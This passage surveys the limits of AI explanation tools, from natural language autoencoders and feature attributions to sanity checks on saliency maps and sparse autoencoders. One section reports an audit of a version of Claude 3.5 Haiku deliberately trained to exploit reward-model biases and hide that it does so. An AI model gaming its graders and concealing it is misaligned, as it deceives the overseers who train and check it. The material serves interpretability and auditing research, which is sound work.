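An oracle's answer can also come from the question itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the questions changed the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points.

Their main proposal, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), does without questions. It has the same shape as an SAE, but with ordinary prose in the middle. One language model, the verbalizer, takes in an activation and writes a few short paragraphs. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

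$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activation}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean}}$$

Their NLAs score between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that using the text gives 70% less error than guessing the average activation every time.

This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first train the verbalizer on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and guesses what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of it. That stage alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished explanations keep the style of those summaries, and the researchers acknowledge that the explanations must also carry over unknown biases.

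Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations for hidden codes by shuffling them, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse on the altered versions, so it was apparently using their meaning. The researchers also tested whether editing an explanation could change what the model wrote. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 writes a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA text for the line break between the two already mentioned a rabbit. Attribution graphs had earlier shown "rabbit" active at the same point in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers edited the text so that rabbits became mice and carrots became cheese, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then favoured rhymes on "mouse" and "house", though the steering worked only about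 half the time.

That is evidence that the rabbit mattered. It supports the theme of the text, but the same text also referred to lines of verse that weren't in the prompt. The researchers advise reading for themes and trusting claims more when they recur across neighbouring tokens.

The tool is also limited by the compute it needs and the amount of text it produces. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips. The NLA writes about 500 tokens of prose for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token conversation in full would produce five million tokens for a person or a program to read.

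### Agents that run the investigation

The reader of these tools' output is increasingly another model. An interpretability agent is a language model that is given tools like these and a model to investigate. It runs its own experiments and writes a report. Tigges and colleagues used agents to describe individual neurons, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to audit a whole model.

The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had deliberately trained to behave badly. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 quirks in reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. One supposed quirk was giving higher grades to recipes that contained chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of the quirks and to conceal that it was doing so. The investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the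 target and, depending on the trial, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to discover that the target had learned that its odd habits matched documented biases in reward models, and noticing the habits alone did not count.

In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, applied the NLA across the answer and found text describing the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without seeing any training data. SAEs did not reliably help.

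This result is impressive, but many models were involved in producing and grading it. A verbalizer that had learned its style from Claude Opus 4.5 turned the target's activations into prose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used that prose to write the report, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the report was right. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until Opus agreed with them. They also added a rule that gives credit for evidence from the target's internals, because an earlier version of the grader had undervalued it. The rule is defensible, but it favors the kind of evidence that an NLA supplies.

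The agent's search habits mattered as much as its tools. When it could search all the training data, it mostly looked in the later stages, apparently because it expected misbehaviour to start there. When it could search only the early data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the fake study almost at once. In those trials the NLA did not help, and the researchers describe it as almost a distraction.

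## Mathematical limits on explanation, and the case for simpler models

Since 2020, researchers have proved several results about weaknesses that every explanation tool of a certain kind must have. Better engineering can't remove these weaknesses, though it may fix problems such as a garbled label or an investigating agent that searches in the wrong place. The results are easy to overstate because each holds only under particular conditions, and real models meet some of those conditions much more readily than others.

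### Attributions and the effect of a change

SHAP and integrated gradients both obey the sum rule, which mathematicians call completeness. Both are also linear, meaning that when a model adds up one curve per input feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its curve were the whole model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models, someone who sees only attributions with these two properties is not guaranteed to beat a coin toss at working out how the output would respond to a change in a feature.

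A model with one input feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, an applicant earning £50,000 scores 0.60, and the average score over the baseline is 0.40. The sum rule requires income's attribution to be the difference, 0.20. The attribution is 0.20 whether the score is rising or falling at £50,000, as long as the scores at distant incomes bring the average to 0.40. If the model is flexible, those distant scores can always be adjusted to produce that average. Linearity extends the argument to models with many input features.

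Take any rule for reading the bars, such as "a positive bar for income means that earning more would help". Call its chance of being right about a model whose score rises its specificity, and its chance of being right about a model whose score falls its sensitivity, counting in each case the model on which the rule does worst. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

and tossing a coin already achieves 1.

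The theorem has two conditions. The baseline must include some cases outside the neighbourhood of interest, which nearly every baseline does. The model must also come from a class that allows the bending, such as ordinary neural networks. Linear models don't allow it, and attributions describe them correctly.

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases, since a worst case may not be typical. In a family of very simple random curves, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attribution methods correctly showed if raising or lowering an input feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients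 and LIME, which use only the model's behavior near the case being explained, did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was near guessing on the three image datasets. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate input feature, and the study left out the tree-based models that many dashboards explain.

People do draw the inference that the theorem rules out. In a study of cancer trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. That doesn't follow, as the example of the loan applicant's empty bar illustrates.

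Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model until one knows it. To find out whether an input feature matters within a range of width *δ*, try *n* random values in that range and see whether the output moves. If the output can't change faster than *L* per unit, an effect of size *ε* can't hide in a sliver of the range, and the chance of catching it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

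With the limit on steepness, *L*, set at 1, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time and never produce a false alarm. The impossibility theorem for attributions still holds under this limit. But the number of runs that querying requires grows exponentially with the number of input features varied together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features. A bank could do that many runs for one suspicious group of columns, but not for every combination of forty columns.

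### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau's theorem concerns attributions that obey the sum rule. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly what an explanation of a tabular model's prediction lets the recipient rule out that the prediction alone does not. They compare all the models in some class that would give the applicant her score with those that would also give her this explanation. The explanation is informative if the second group allows fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other people than the first.

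By this test, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. Ordinary counterfactuals are uninformative too. Suppose the bank tells a refused applicant that an income of £40,000 would have been enough. If nothing limits how often the model's decision can switch as income rises, the model might still refuse her at £41,000. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest one is more informative, because it implies that everyone closer to the applicant is also refused. The search software that dashboards use rarely offers that guarantee.

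SHAP is also uninformative for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth, even though it recovers the exact height of each curve at the applicant's own values. These curves can jump, so knowing the height at one point doesn't help determine the height at the next. Collecting explanations for any finite number of people doesn't help either.

All of this holds only if a tree's depth is unlimited. Every real tree has a maximum depth, and SHAP becomes informative once the recipient knows a maximum, but this offers little reassurance.

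The example forest of 50 trees, each up to five tests deep, is equivalent to a single tree up to 250 tests deep. For a tree that deep, the proof for limited depth relies on a sample of more than 2²⁵⁰ people. SHAP might become informative with a much smaller sample, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Günther and colleagues also count only what the recipient can rule out with certainty, and don't address what she could reasonably consider likely. They don't conclude that explanations are useless. A programmer looking for a bug can act on a hint and drop it if it doesn't help, but a refused applicant usually can't. Günther and colleagues recommend supplementing the explanation in cases like hers with facts about the model's complexity or stability.

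### The dispute over Shapley values

The objections to Shapley values are older and use simpler mathematics. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model that multiplies its inputs together, where the inputs are independent and average zero. With inputs of 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each input gets a Shapley value of 5. With inputs of 2 and 5, each gets 5 again, so the values don't show how large each input was.

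Another of their models has a single input *x*, with an average of 0, and computes 2 − (*x* − 1)². The average output is 0. Someone with *x* = 1 scores 2, the highest score possible, and *x* gets an attribution of +2. She might see the positive bar, notice that her *x* is above average, and decide to raise it, but raising it to 2 would lower her score to 1.

They also show that attributions can depend on how many columns the data have. In the loan model with all four kinds of applicant equally common, income gets 0.175 and the existing loan 0.025. If the bank's table has a second column recording the same loan, and the software fills gaps with conditional stand-ins, the model's scores stay the same for every applicant, but income gets 0.183 and the two loan columns get 0.008 each. Together, the two loan columns get a third less than the single column did.

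Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue more directly that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above the relevant ones. Their small example works like a warning light that comes on only when maintenance mode is off and exactly one of three sensors has tripped. Suppose maintenance mode is off and no sensor has tripped, so the light is dark. Tripping any one sensor would turn it on. Switching maintenance mode on would change nothing, because the light stays dark in either mode while no sensor has tripped. With all sixteen combinations equally likely, the exact Shapley values are 0.17 for maintenance mode and −0.12 for each sensor, so a bar chart of these values would show the longest bar for the input that makes no difference.

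Researchers checked all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no inputs that don't always return the same answer. In 62% of the functions, Shapley values ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in at least one case. Across all cases, this happened about one time in ten, and an irrelevant input came first outright in fewer than two cases in a thousand. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the misranking can occur with any number of yes-or-no inputs, but leaves open how common it is in the functions people use.

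A defender of Shapley values can reply that the 0.17 is a correct answer to a different question. The light is on in 3 of all sixteen combinations, and in 3 of the 8 with maintenance mode off. Learning that maintenance mode is off therefore doubles the expected output, and the Shapley value reflects that increase. Kumar and colleagues themselves note that one can read the values as answers to "why this output, and not the average output?" The reply seems right as a defence of the calculation, and it makes Marques-Silva and Huang's verdict that the concept is "fundamentally flawed" look too sweeping. It is a weaker defence of the chart, because someone looking at a dark warning light wants to know why it is dark, and would check the maintenance switch.

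### More than one explanation for the same behaviour

When a bank retrains a model on the same data, the new model can be just as accurate but rely on different input features, so the question of which features matter most can have several answers. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when this happens, no ranking of the features can at once be faithful to each model, the same for all of them, and decisive about every pair of features.

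The proof takes four lines. Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income are closely correlated, and one training run produces a model that relies more on income while another produces a model that relies more on the debt ratio. A single ranking for both models will be wrong about one of them unless it ranks the two factors as tied. The theorem is almost obvious from this example, and it matters in practice because the situation arises often. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

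One recommendation is to average the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models and report ties where the averages can't separate two input features. This makes the ranking stable, but it describes what the training procedure tends to produce rather than the particular model used to refuse an applicant. A bank can still rank that model's input features faithfully, but it has to accept that the main reason on the refusal letter might have been different if training had started with different random numbers.

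Tools that look inside a network have the same problem. For example, suppose a tiny network outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. It might check whether at least one input is on and then rule out the case where both are, or it might check separately for "first without second" and "second without first" and combine the results. Both accounts predict every output correctly, so researchers usually try to choose between them with intervention tests like those they run on attribution graphs.

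*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) applied strict versions of these causal tests to small trained networks and found many different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour perfectly, with several valid interpretations of each circuit. The tests did not establish where in the network the calculation happened or what it was. So although swapping Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku rules out the theory that the model had only memorised a sentence, other explanations might pass the same test.

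How much this matters depends on what the account is for. If two accounts predict the same response to every intervention an engineer might make, the engineer can use either. An auditor who wants to know what the model will do in an untried situation has a harder problem, because the accounts could predict different things there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, adds that an analysis often finds one real causal pathway without showing whether others contribute, and that finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour. The survey treats these as open challenges, "not fundamental barriers", and nobody has proved that they are fundamental barriers for larger networks.

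### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that high-stakes decisions should rest on glassbox models, which people can understand directly, rather than on explanations of black boxes. She reasons that an explanation that agreed with the model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so if it were also simple, one could use it instead of the model. If the explanation doesn't always agree, it is wrong about some inputs, and a judge or doctor can't tell whether the current case is one of them.

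Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that an explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some input. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, so an explanation that always matched the model would be a shorter program for the same function, which is impossible. The two might disagree on only one input in a billion. The theorem also depends on the complexity of the function, not the number of weights. A network with a billion weights has a perfect one-line explanation if all it does is label people high-risk when they have five or more prior arrests.

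That loophole narrows when the task itself is hard. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved an inequality that, leaving out small terms, comes to

$$\text{average surprise} + \text{average length of explanation} \ \ge\ \text{average complexity of the right answers}$$

with everything in bits. Surprise is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. If the right answers take 1,000 bits to specify on average and the model's surprise is 300, a completely faithful explanation needs about 700 bits per input. That is only 100 characters of plain text. If all the figures were a thousand times larger, it would be 100,000 characters, and nobody would read it. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that there is little hope of computing the right-hand side for a real task, so the theorem can't say which of these situations a given model is in. Their standard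 of faithfulness is also extreme. The explanation must allow a program to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes.

Suzuki and Wang start from much the same premise as Rudin but give the opposite advice. They say that because explanations of good models of complex tasks cannot be completely faithful, researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

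This reply is strong, because an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. "Removing her loan alone would turn this approval into a refusal" is short and exactly true of the loan model, though it doesn't cover any other applicant. "The model never reads the applicant's sex" could be exactly true of a model with a billion weights. Rudin's argument works against stand-in models, which make a prediction for every input and so must be wrong about some of them, but not against a limited claim that someone has checked.

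People may still read too much into explanations that make only limited claims. Charts seldom come with a statement of their purpose, and Günther and colleagues point out that people routinely treat an explanation of one case as a guide to others. A bank's developer may know that a bar on a chart describes one applicant against one baseline, but an applicant who sees only the bar would not. An accurate partial explanation may also be hard to obtain. *The Query Channel* (2026) shows that tools that mask parts of the input, such as LIME, may be unable to recover a simple explanation even when one exists.

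*The Query Channel* describes an information limit, which a simple count illustrates. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 input features out of 100, so finding out which 5 a model uses takes at least 27 yes-or-no answers, no matter how well one picks the questions. Random masking and noisy outputs increase that number.

### What glassbox models cost in accuracy

Rudin's advice is easy to follow when a glassbox model is just as accurate, as it sometimes is for tables of data. The re-arrest scorecard, for example, was roughly as accurate as the commercial tools. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and questions whether high-stakes decisions ever really need an opaque model. It also criticizes most people for never trying to build a readable one. That criticism is fair, but the paper's doubt about needing opaque models is an opinion that one scorecard can't establish.

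The loan model shows how a readable model can lose accuracy. Without a joint term for income and loan, the best additive model gives every ordinary earner 0.25 and every high earner 0.55. It is off by 0.05 for everyone, and it approves the high earner without a loan, whom the original refuses. One joint term is easy to add, but forty input features have 780 possible pairs, and a model that needed most of them would be too complicated to serve as a glassbox. How much accuracy a readable model gives up therefore depends on how many such interactions the data contain, and apparently few matter for predicting re-arrest.

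A readable model can still give arbitrary reasons. Caraker and colleagues note that Lasso, a standard method for fitting short weighted sums, keeps one of a group of correlated input features and drops the rest. Which one it keeps can be a matter of chance. An applicant could follow every step of her scorecard, yet another equally accurate scorecard could have given her a different reason.

Images are harder because a scorecard needs meaningful columns, and a single pixel has no meaning on its own. Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where readable models could replace opaque ones. Such designs tend to keep a neural network for recognising parts of the picture and make only the last step readable, so a doctor could see that a patch of a scan counted towards the diagnosis but not how the network recognised it. Successful examples show that this can work for particular tasks, but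 not that it can be done in general without losing accuracy.

For text, the most ambitious attempt comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds language models meant to be interpretable from the start. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs says its model can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to concepts a person can understand, and to its training data. The company trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports performance within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. That is better than the usual assumption that interpretability reduces performance would predict. But the comparison doesn't show how much the interpretable design itself affects performance, since the models differ in other ways too. The best test would compare it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data.

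In June, Guide Labs followed up with *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which covers models across a thousandfold range of training compute. Both capability and interpretability improved with scale, which is evidence against the fear that larger models must become harder to interpret. But interpretable models could still trail opaque ones by a fixed amount. If opaque models went from 50 to 70 on some test while interpretable ones went from 45 to 65, both would have improved, but the gap would still be five points.

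It is also unclear how readable the model is. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, describes it as basically an ordinary network whose final activity passes through a sparse autoencoder just before the output, with training that pushes the autoencoder's items to match labelled concepts. The post's author worries that the model could look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Guide Labs reports that users can change what the model writes by suppressing or amplifying a concept, which is some evidence that the concepts have an effect. But if the post describes the design correctly, the layers that decide which concepts to activate are as opaque as those of any other language model. A user could see that the concept "medical risk" led the model to refuse a question, but would still need a post-hoc tool to find out why the model connected the question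 with medical risk.

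## Tests of explanation tools against known answers

A theorem can prove that a tool must fail on some model, but not how often it fails on the models people use. Measuring that requires already knowing the right explanation, and nobody knows it for a large trained network. Researchers therefore build cases in which they control the answer. They scramble a network so that nothing it learned remains, generate data from a recipe of their own, or deliberately train a flaw into a model. Then they check whether the tool finds what they put there, or finds something they know is absent.

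### Heat maps of a scrambled network

In the best-known test of this kind, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). After each step they redrew the heat maps for the same photographs, including one of a small bird called a junco. By the end the network could no longer recognise birds, so a map of its reasons for recognising one should have lost its original pattern.

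Maps made from plain gradients changed when parts of the network were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. An edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data, produced strikingly similar pictures. An engineer who used guided backpropagation to debug a model may therefore have seen only the edges in the photograph.

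With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions lost all relation to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still make out the bird. It stayed visible because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Suppose the baseline is black, one pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and its neighbour 0.1, and a random network gives them average gradients of 1 and −1. Their attributions are 0.9 and −0.1. A map coloured by the size of the attributions, ignoring sign, shows the first pixel nine times as strongly as the second, so the shape of a bright object can remain visible even when the network is random.

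Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training images' labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, so the map looked like a sensible explanation even though the training labels were random.

Later work made the verdicts on particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, the maps highlighted that object and differed from a random network's maps, and guided backpropagation passed the checks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to scrambled weights.

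Passing the test doesn't prove much. A program that turned a network's weights into coloured static would pass, because different weights would give different static.

### Good scores for a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and a judge scored the descriptions using highlighted tokens. Neuronpedia shows the same kind of score. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions scored lower for the smallest.

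The descriptions of the random networks could still be correct. A random network starts from the same numbers each time the word "Colorado" appears, so an SAE can find a direction for that word, and "the word Colorado" correctly describes when the learned feature is active. Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by giving every occurrence of a word a new random code, and the scores fell to about chance. A good score therefore shows that a description fits a pattern of activity, but not that training contributed to the pattern.

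A different measure did separate the two kinds of network. For each learned feature, take the share *p* of its activity that falls on each distinct token *t*, and compute the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A learned feature that is active only on "Colorado" has an entropy of 0, while one that is equally active on the names of eight states has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from early layers to late ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it tended to stay low. This result suggests that SAEs do find something real in trained models, and Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise, but the label score on a dashboard page doesn't measure what they find.

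Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations whose components were known. They made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding together about 20 vectors from a fixed set of 3,200. They then gave four leading types of SAE exactly 3,200 slots each and set them to use 20 at a time. Researchers working with a real model don't know the right value for either setting.

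When some arrows were common and others rare, as concepts are in real text, all four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the arrows, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the arrows they found were among the most common. As with the "cat with car" direction, an SAE could reconstruct the data well without finding the right parts. Missing the rare arrows is a particular problem for safety work, because a model that sometimes represents a plan to deceive its user presumably doesn't do so in most sentences.

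In one version of the test, where all arrows were equally common, a type of SAE called TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while a close relative called BatchTopK closely matched only 3 out of 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this difference to TopK's stricter limit on how many items can be active. The artificial data assume superposition, with arrows pointing in random directions, so SAEs may do better on real networks. However, SAEs are usually applied to the residual stream, where even critics of superposition in neurons expect superposition.

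The researchers then used real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to compare ordinary SAEs with ones they had partly fixed at random values. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of their descriptions, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at picking out concepts such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits to the model.

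One of these handicaps is milder than it sounds, because each direction could still move during training as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction of length 1 with a component of 0.8 along its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along something it learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so such an SAE can learn a fair amount. Still, its standard scores are nearly the same as an unrestricted SAE's, so those scores aren't enough to show that the unrestricted SAE found the right directions.

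### The dead salmon and its remedy

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time flagged spots in its brain as responding to the emotions in the pictures. This was a statistical error. If an analyst tests 10,000 spots, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will look significant by chance.

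*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has the same trouble, and that the cure is to test every finding against an explicit alternative. The analyst runs the method on the real network and records how well the explanation fits. Then she runs the same method on *B* altered networks that lack whatever she claims to have found, and counts how many of them do at least as well:

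$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of altered networks that match or beat the real one}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 out of 100 scrambled networks match the real one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 scrambled networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read information from a network's activity. Probes on BERT, an early language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. Much of the information was already in the words, and a random network passes it along.

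Some results survived the stricter test. Researchers had earlier reported that language models contain a rough map of the world, because a probe can read a place's latitude and longitude from the model's activity. In Pythia-160m, the initial codes for the words in a place name explained about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers on top of those codes, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so this model learns some geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

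Which alternative to use depends on the claim. Researchers can put random layers on top of the real word codes to test whether the information was there from the start, or use a half-trained copy to test whether it came from the later part of training. Many of these controls take little computing time, according to the paper, but some take much more. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end chip to train each SAE, so training one on each of 20 scrambled networks would take about ten days on that chip.

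*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* rightly calls beating a random network "a low bar", since the exhaustive searches of tiny networks showed that several incompatible circuits can all do it. The paper recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits equally well instead of picking one.

### Misleading labels among 16,384 pages

Nobody knows the correct labels for the learned features of a real model. The nearest substitute is an expert who reads the passages and decides whether the label fits. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an interface for doing this in bulk and tried it on 16,384 learned features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Each feature had labels from three language models, and each label had three scores.

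Three researchers with experience of SAEs each spent about two hours inspecting cases that the system chose, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. By this method, 45 to 51% of the learned features had adequate labels. Another 43 to 46% were noisy, meaning that their passages had no coherent pattern to label. A better label-writer would not help with those, because the problem is in the SAE.

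Some faults could be found only by comparing pages. One learned feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a separate feature. Both labels were accurate, but a researcher had to view the two features side by side to see that the SAE had split one pattern at an arbitrary point, leaving an unexplained exception on the "sta" page.

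To check the experts, one of the authors spent about eight hours building a reference set of 233 learned features, with Claude Opus 4.8 labelling them independently and supplying reasons that the author consulted. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with this set by F1, which combines precision (how many of the cases put in a category belong there) with recall (how many of the cases that belong there were found):

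$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Automatic scores alone averaged 0.36 over the five categories. They identified only 10% of the noisy learned features and rated 58% of them as well explained, so anyone who filtered a dashboard by score would keep most of the noisy features. The experts identified 67 to 87% of them.

But each expert's complete set of labels scored only 0.37 to 0.41. The labels they assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, and those the classifier filled in scored 0.23 to 0.29. The classifier filled in nearly all of the 16,384 labels, so the estimate that about half the pages are sound is rough, even though all three experts arrived at something similar. Kim and colleagues also say that the reference set reflects one author's reading of the categories and is not independent truth.

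The experts took a combined 371 minutes to reach final verdicts on 279 learned features, counting repeats. At that pace, one person would need about nine working weeks to judge every feature in this one layer by hand.

The order of reading mattered too. One expert, who read the machine-written summaries before the passages, first rejected a label about things "missing", then accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The same expert also reversed two other rejections. Kim and colleagues regard this as anchoring, and the two experts who read the passages first did not do it. Visitors to a dashboard page would do well to guess the label from the passages before reading it.

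### Six methods and one prediction

With an ordinary model and no planted answer, researchers can at least check whether different tools agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods, including integrated gradients. They used two tables of data, one on 4,937 criminal defendants and one on 1,000 loan applicants, as well as news sentences and photographs. The simplest of their six measures is the overlap between two methods' lists of the *k* most important input features:

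$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of input features on both lists}}{k}$$

On the defendants' data, pairs of methods scored comparatively well on this measure, but chance alone would produce a high score. The data have seven input features and each list named five, so any two lists must share at least three. Random lists share 3.6 on average, an overlap of 0.71.

The methods agreed less on stricter measures. For a neural network trained on the same data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced rankings that ran in opposite directions for some defendants. On news sentences, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and another gradient method, which scored pixels, had a rank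 correlation of 0.001.

Two methods can disagree and both be right. For example, a simple model might score risk as 3 times the number of missed payments plus 0.1 times age. For a 50-year-old with one missed payment, the gradients are 3 and 0.1, so missed payments rank first. Another of the six methods multiplies each gradient by the person's value for that input, which gives 3 and 5, so age ranks first. The first ranking shows how much a small change in each input would change the score, while the second shows how much each input adds to the total of 8. A reader who sees only two rankings labelled "importance" can't tell whether one of them is wrong.

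Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools in their work, and 21 had run into explanations that disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate exercise with about two dozen participants, 86% of the responses showed that participants either chose between explanations by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

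*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This might make the models easier to explain, but it also removes whatever value agreement had as evidence, because the models were trained to produce it. Someone who wants to mislead can also produce a reassuring explanation of a bad model.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

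Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier of newsgroup posts relied on message headers, which is the kind of success people hope for from these tools. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether the tools would also succeed when users did not know what to look for.

The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, after pasting a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. Other versions used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as the cue, and the researchers repeated this with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To check whether a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other categories. They counted the network as flawed if more than 85% of these images switched to the category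 with the cue, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched, whichever cue was added.

For the hospital tag, they compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0:

| Comparison, for hand X-rays | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed network's map of a tagged image, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.67 | 0.81 |
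| Sound network's map of a tagged image, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and sound networks' maps of the same untagged image | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Guided backpropagation has the best result in the top row, but it also marked the tag fairly strongly when the network ignored it. This fits the method's resemblance to an edge detector, since a printed tag has many sharp edges. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would struggle to tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

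The bottom row covers the case where an engineer has no tagged images. A high number there means that the flawed network's maps look like a sound network's, so they don't reveal the flaw. The lower figure for integrated gradients is harder to interpret. The two networks' maps differ, but an engineer normally has only one network, and nothing in its maps of untagged images would point to a hospital tag. None of the heat-map methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even on images that contained the blur.

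Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who had not been warned about possible cues gave a flawed model a median of 4 when they saw no explanation, and 3 when they saw any of three types of explanation. The explanations made people somewhat warier, but not enough to reject the model. When participants knew which cues to consider, only TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance, brought the median down to 2.

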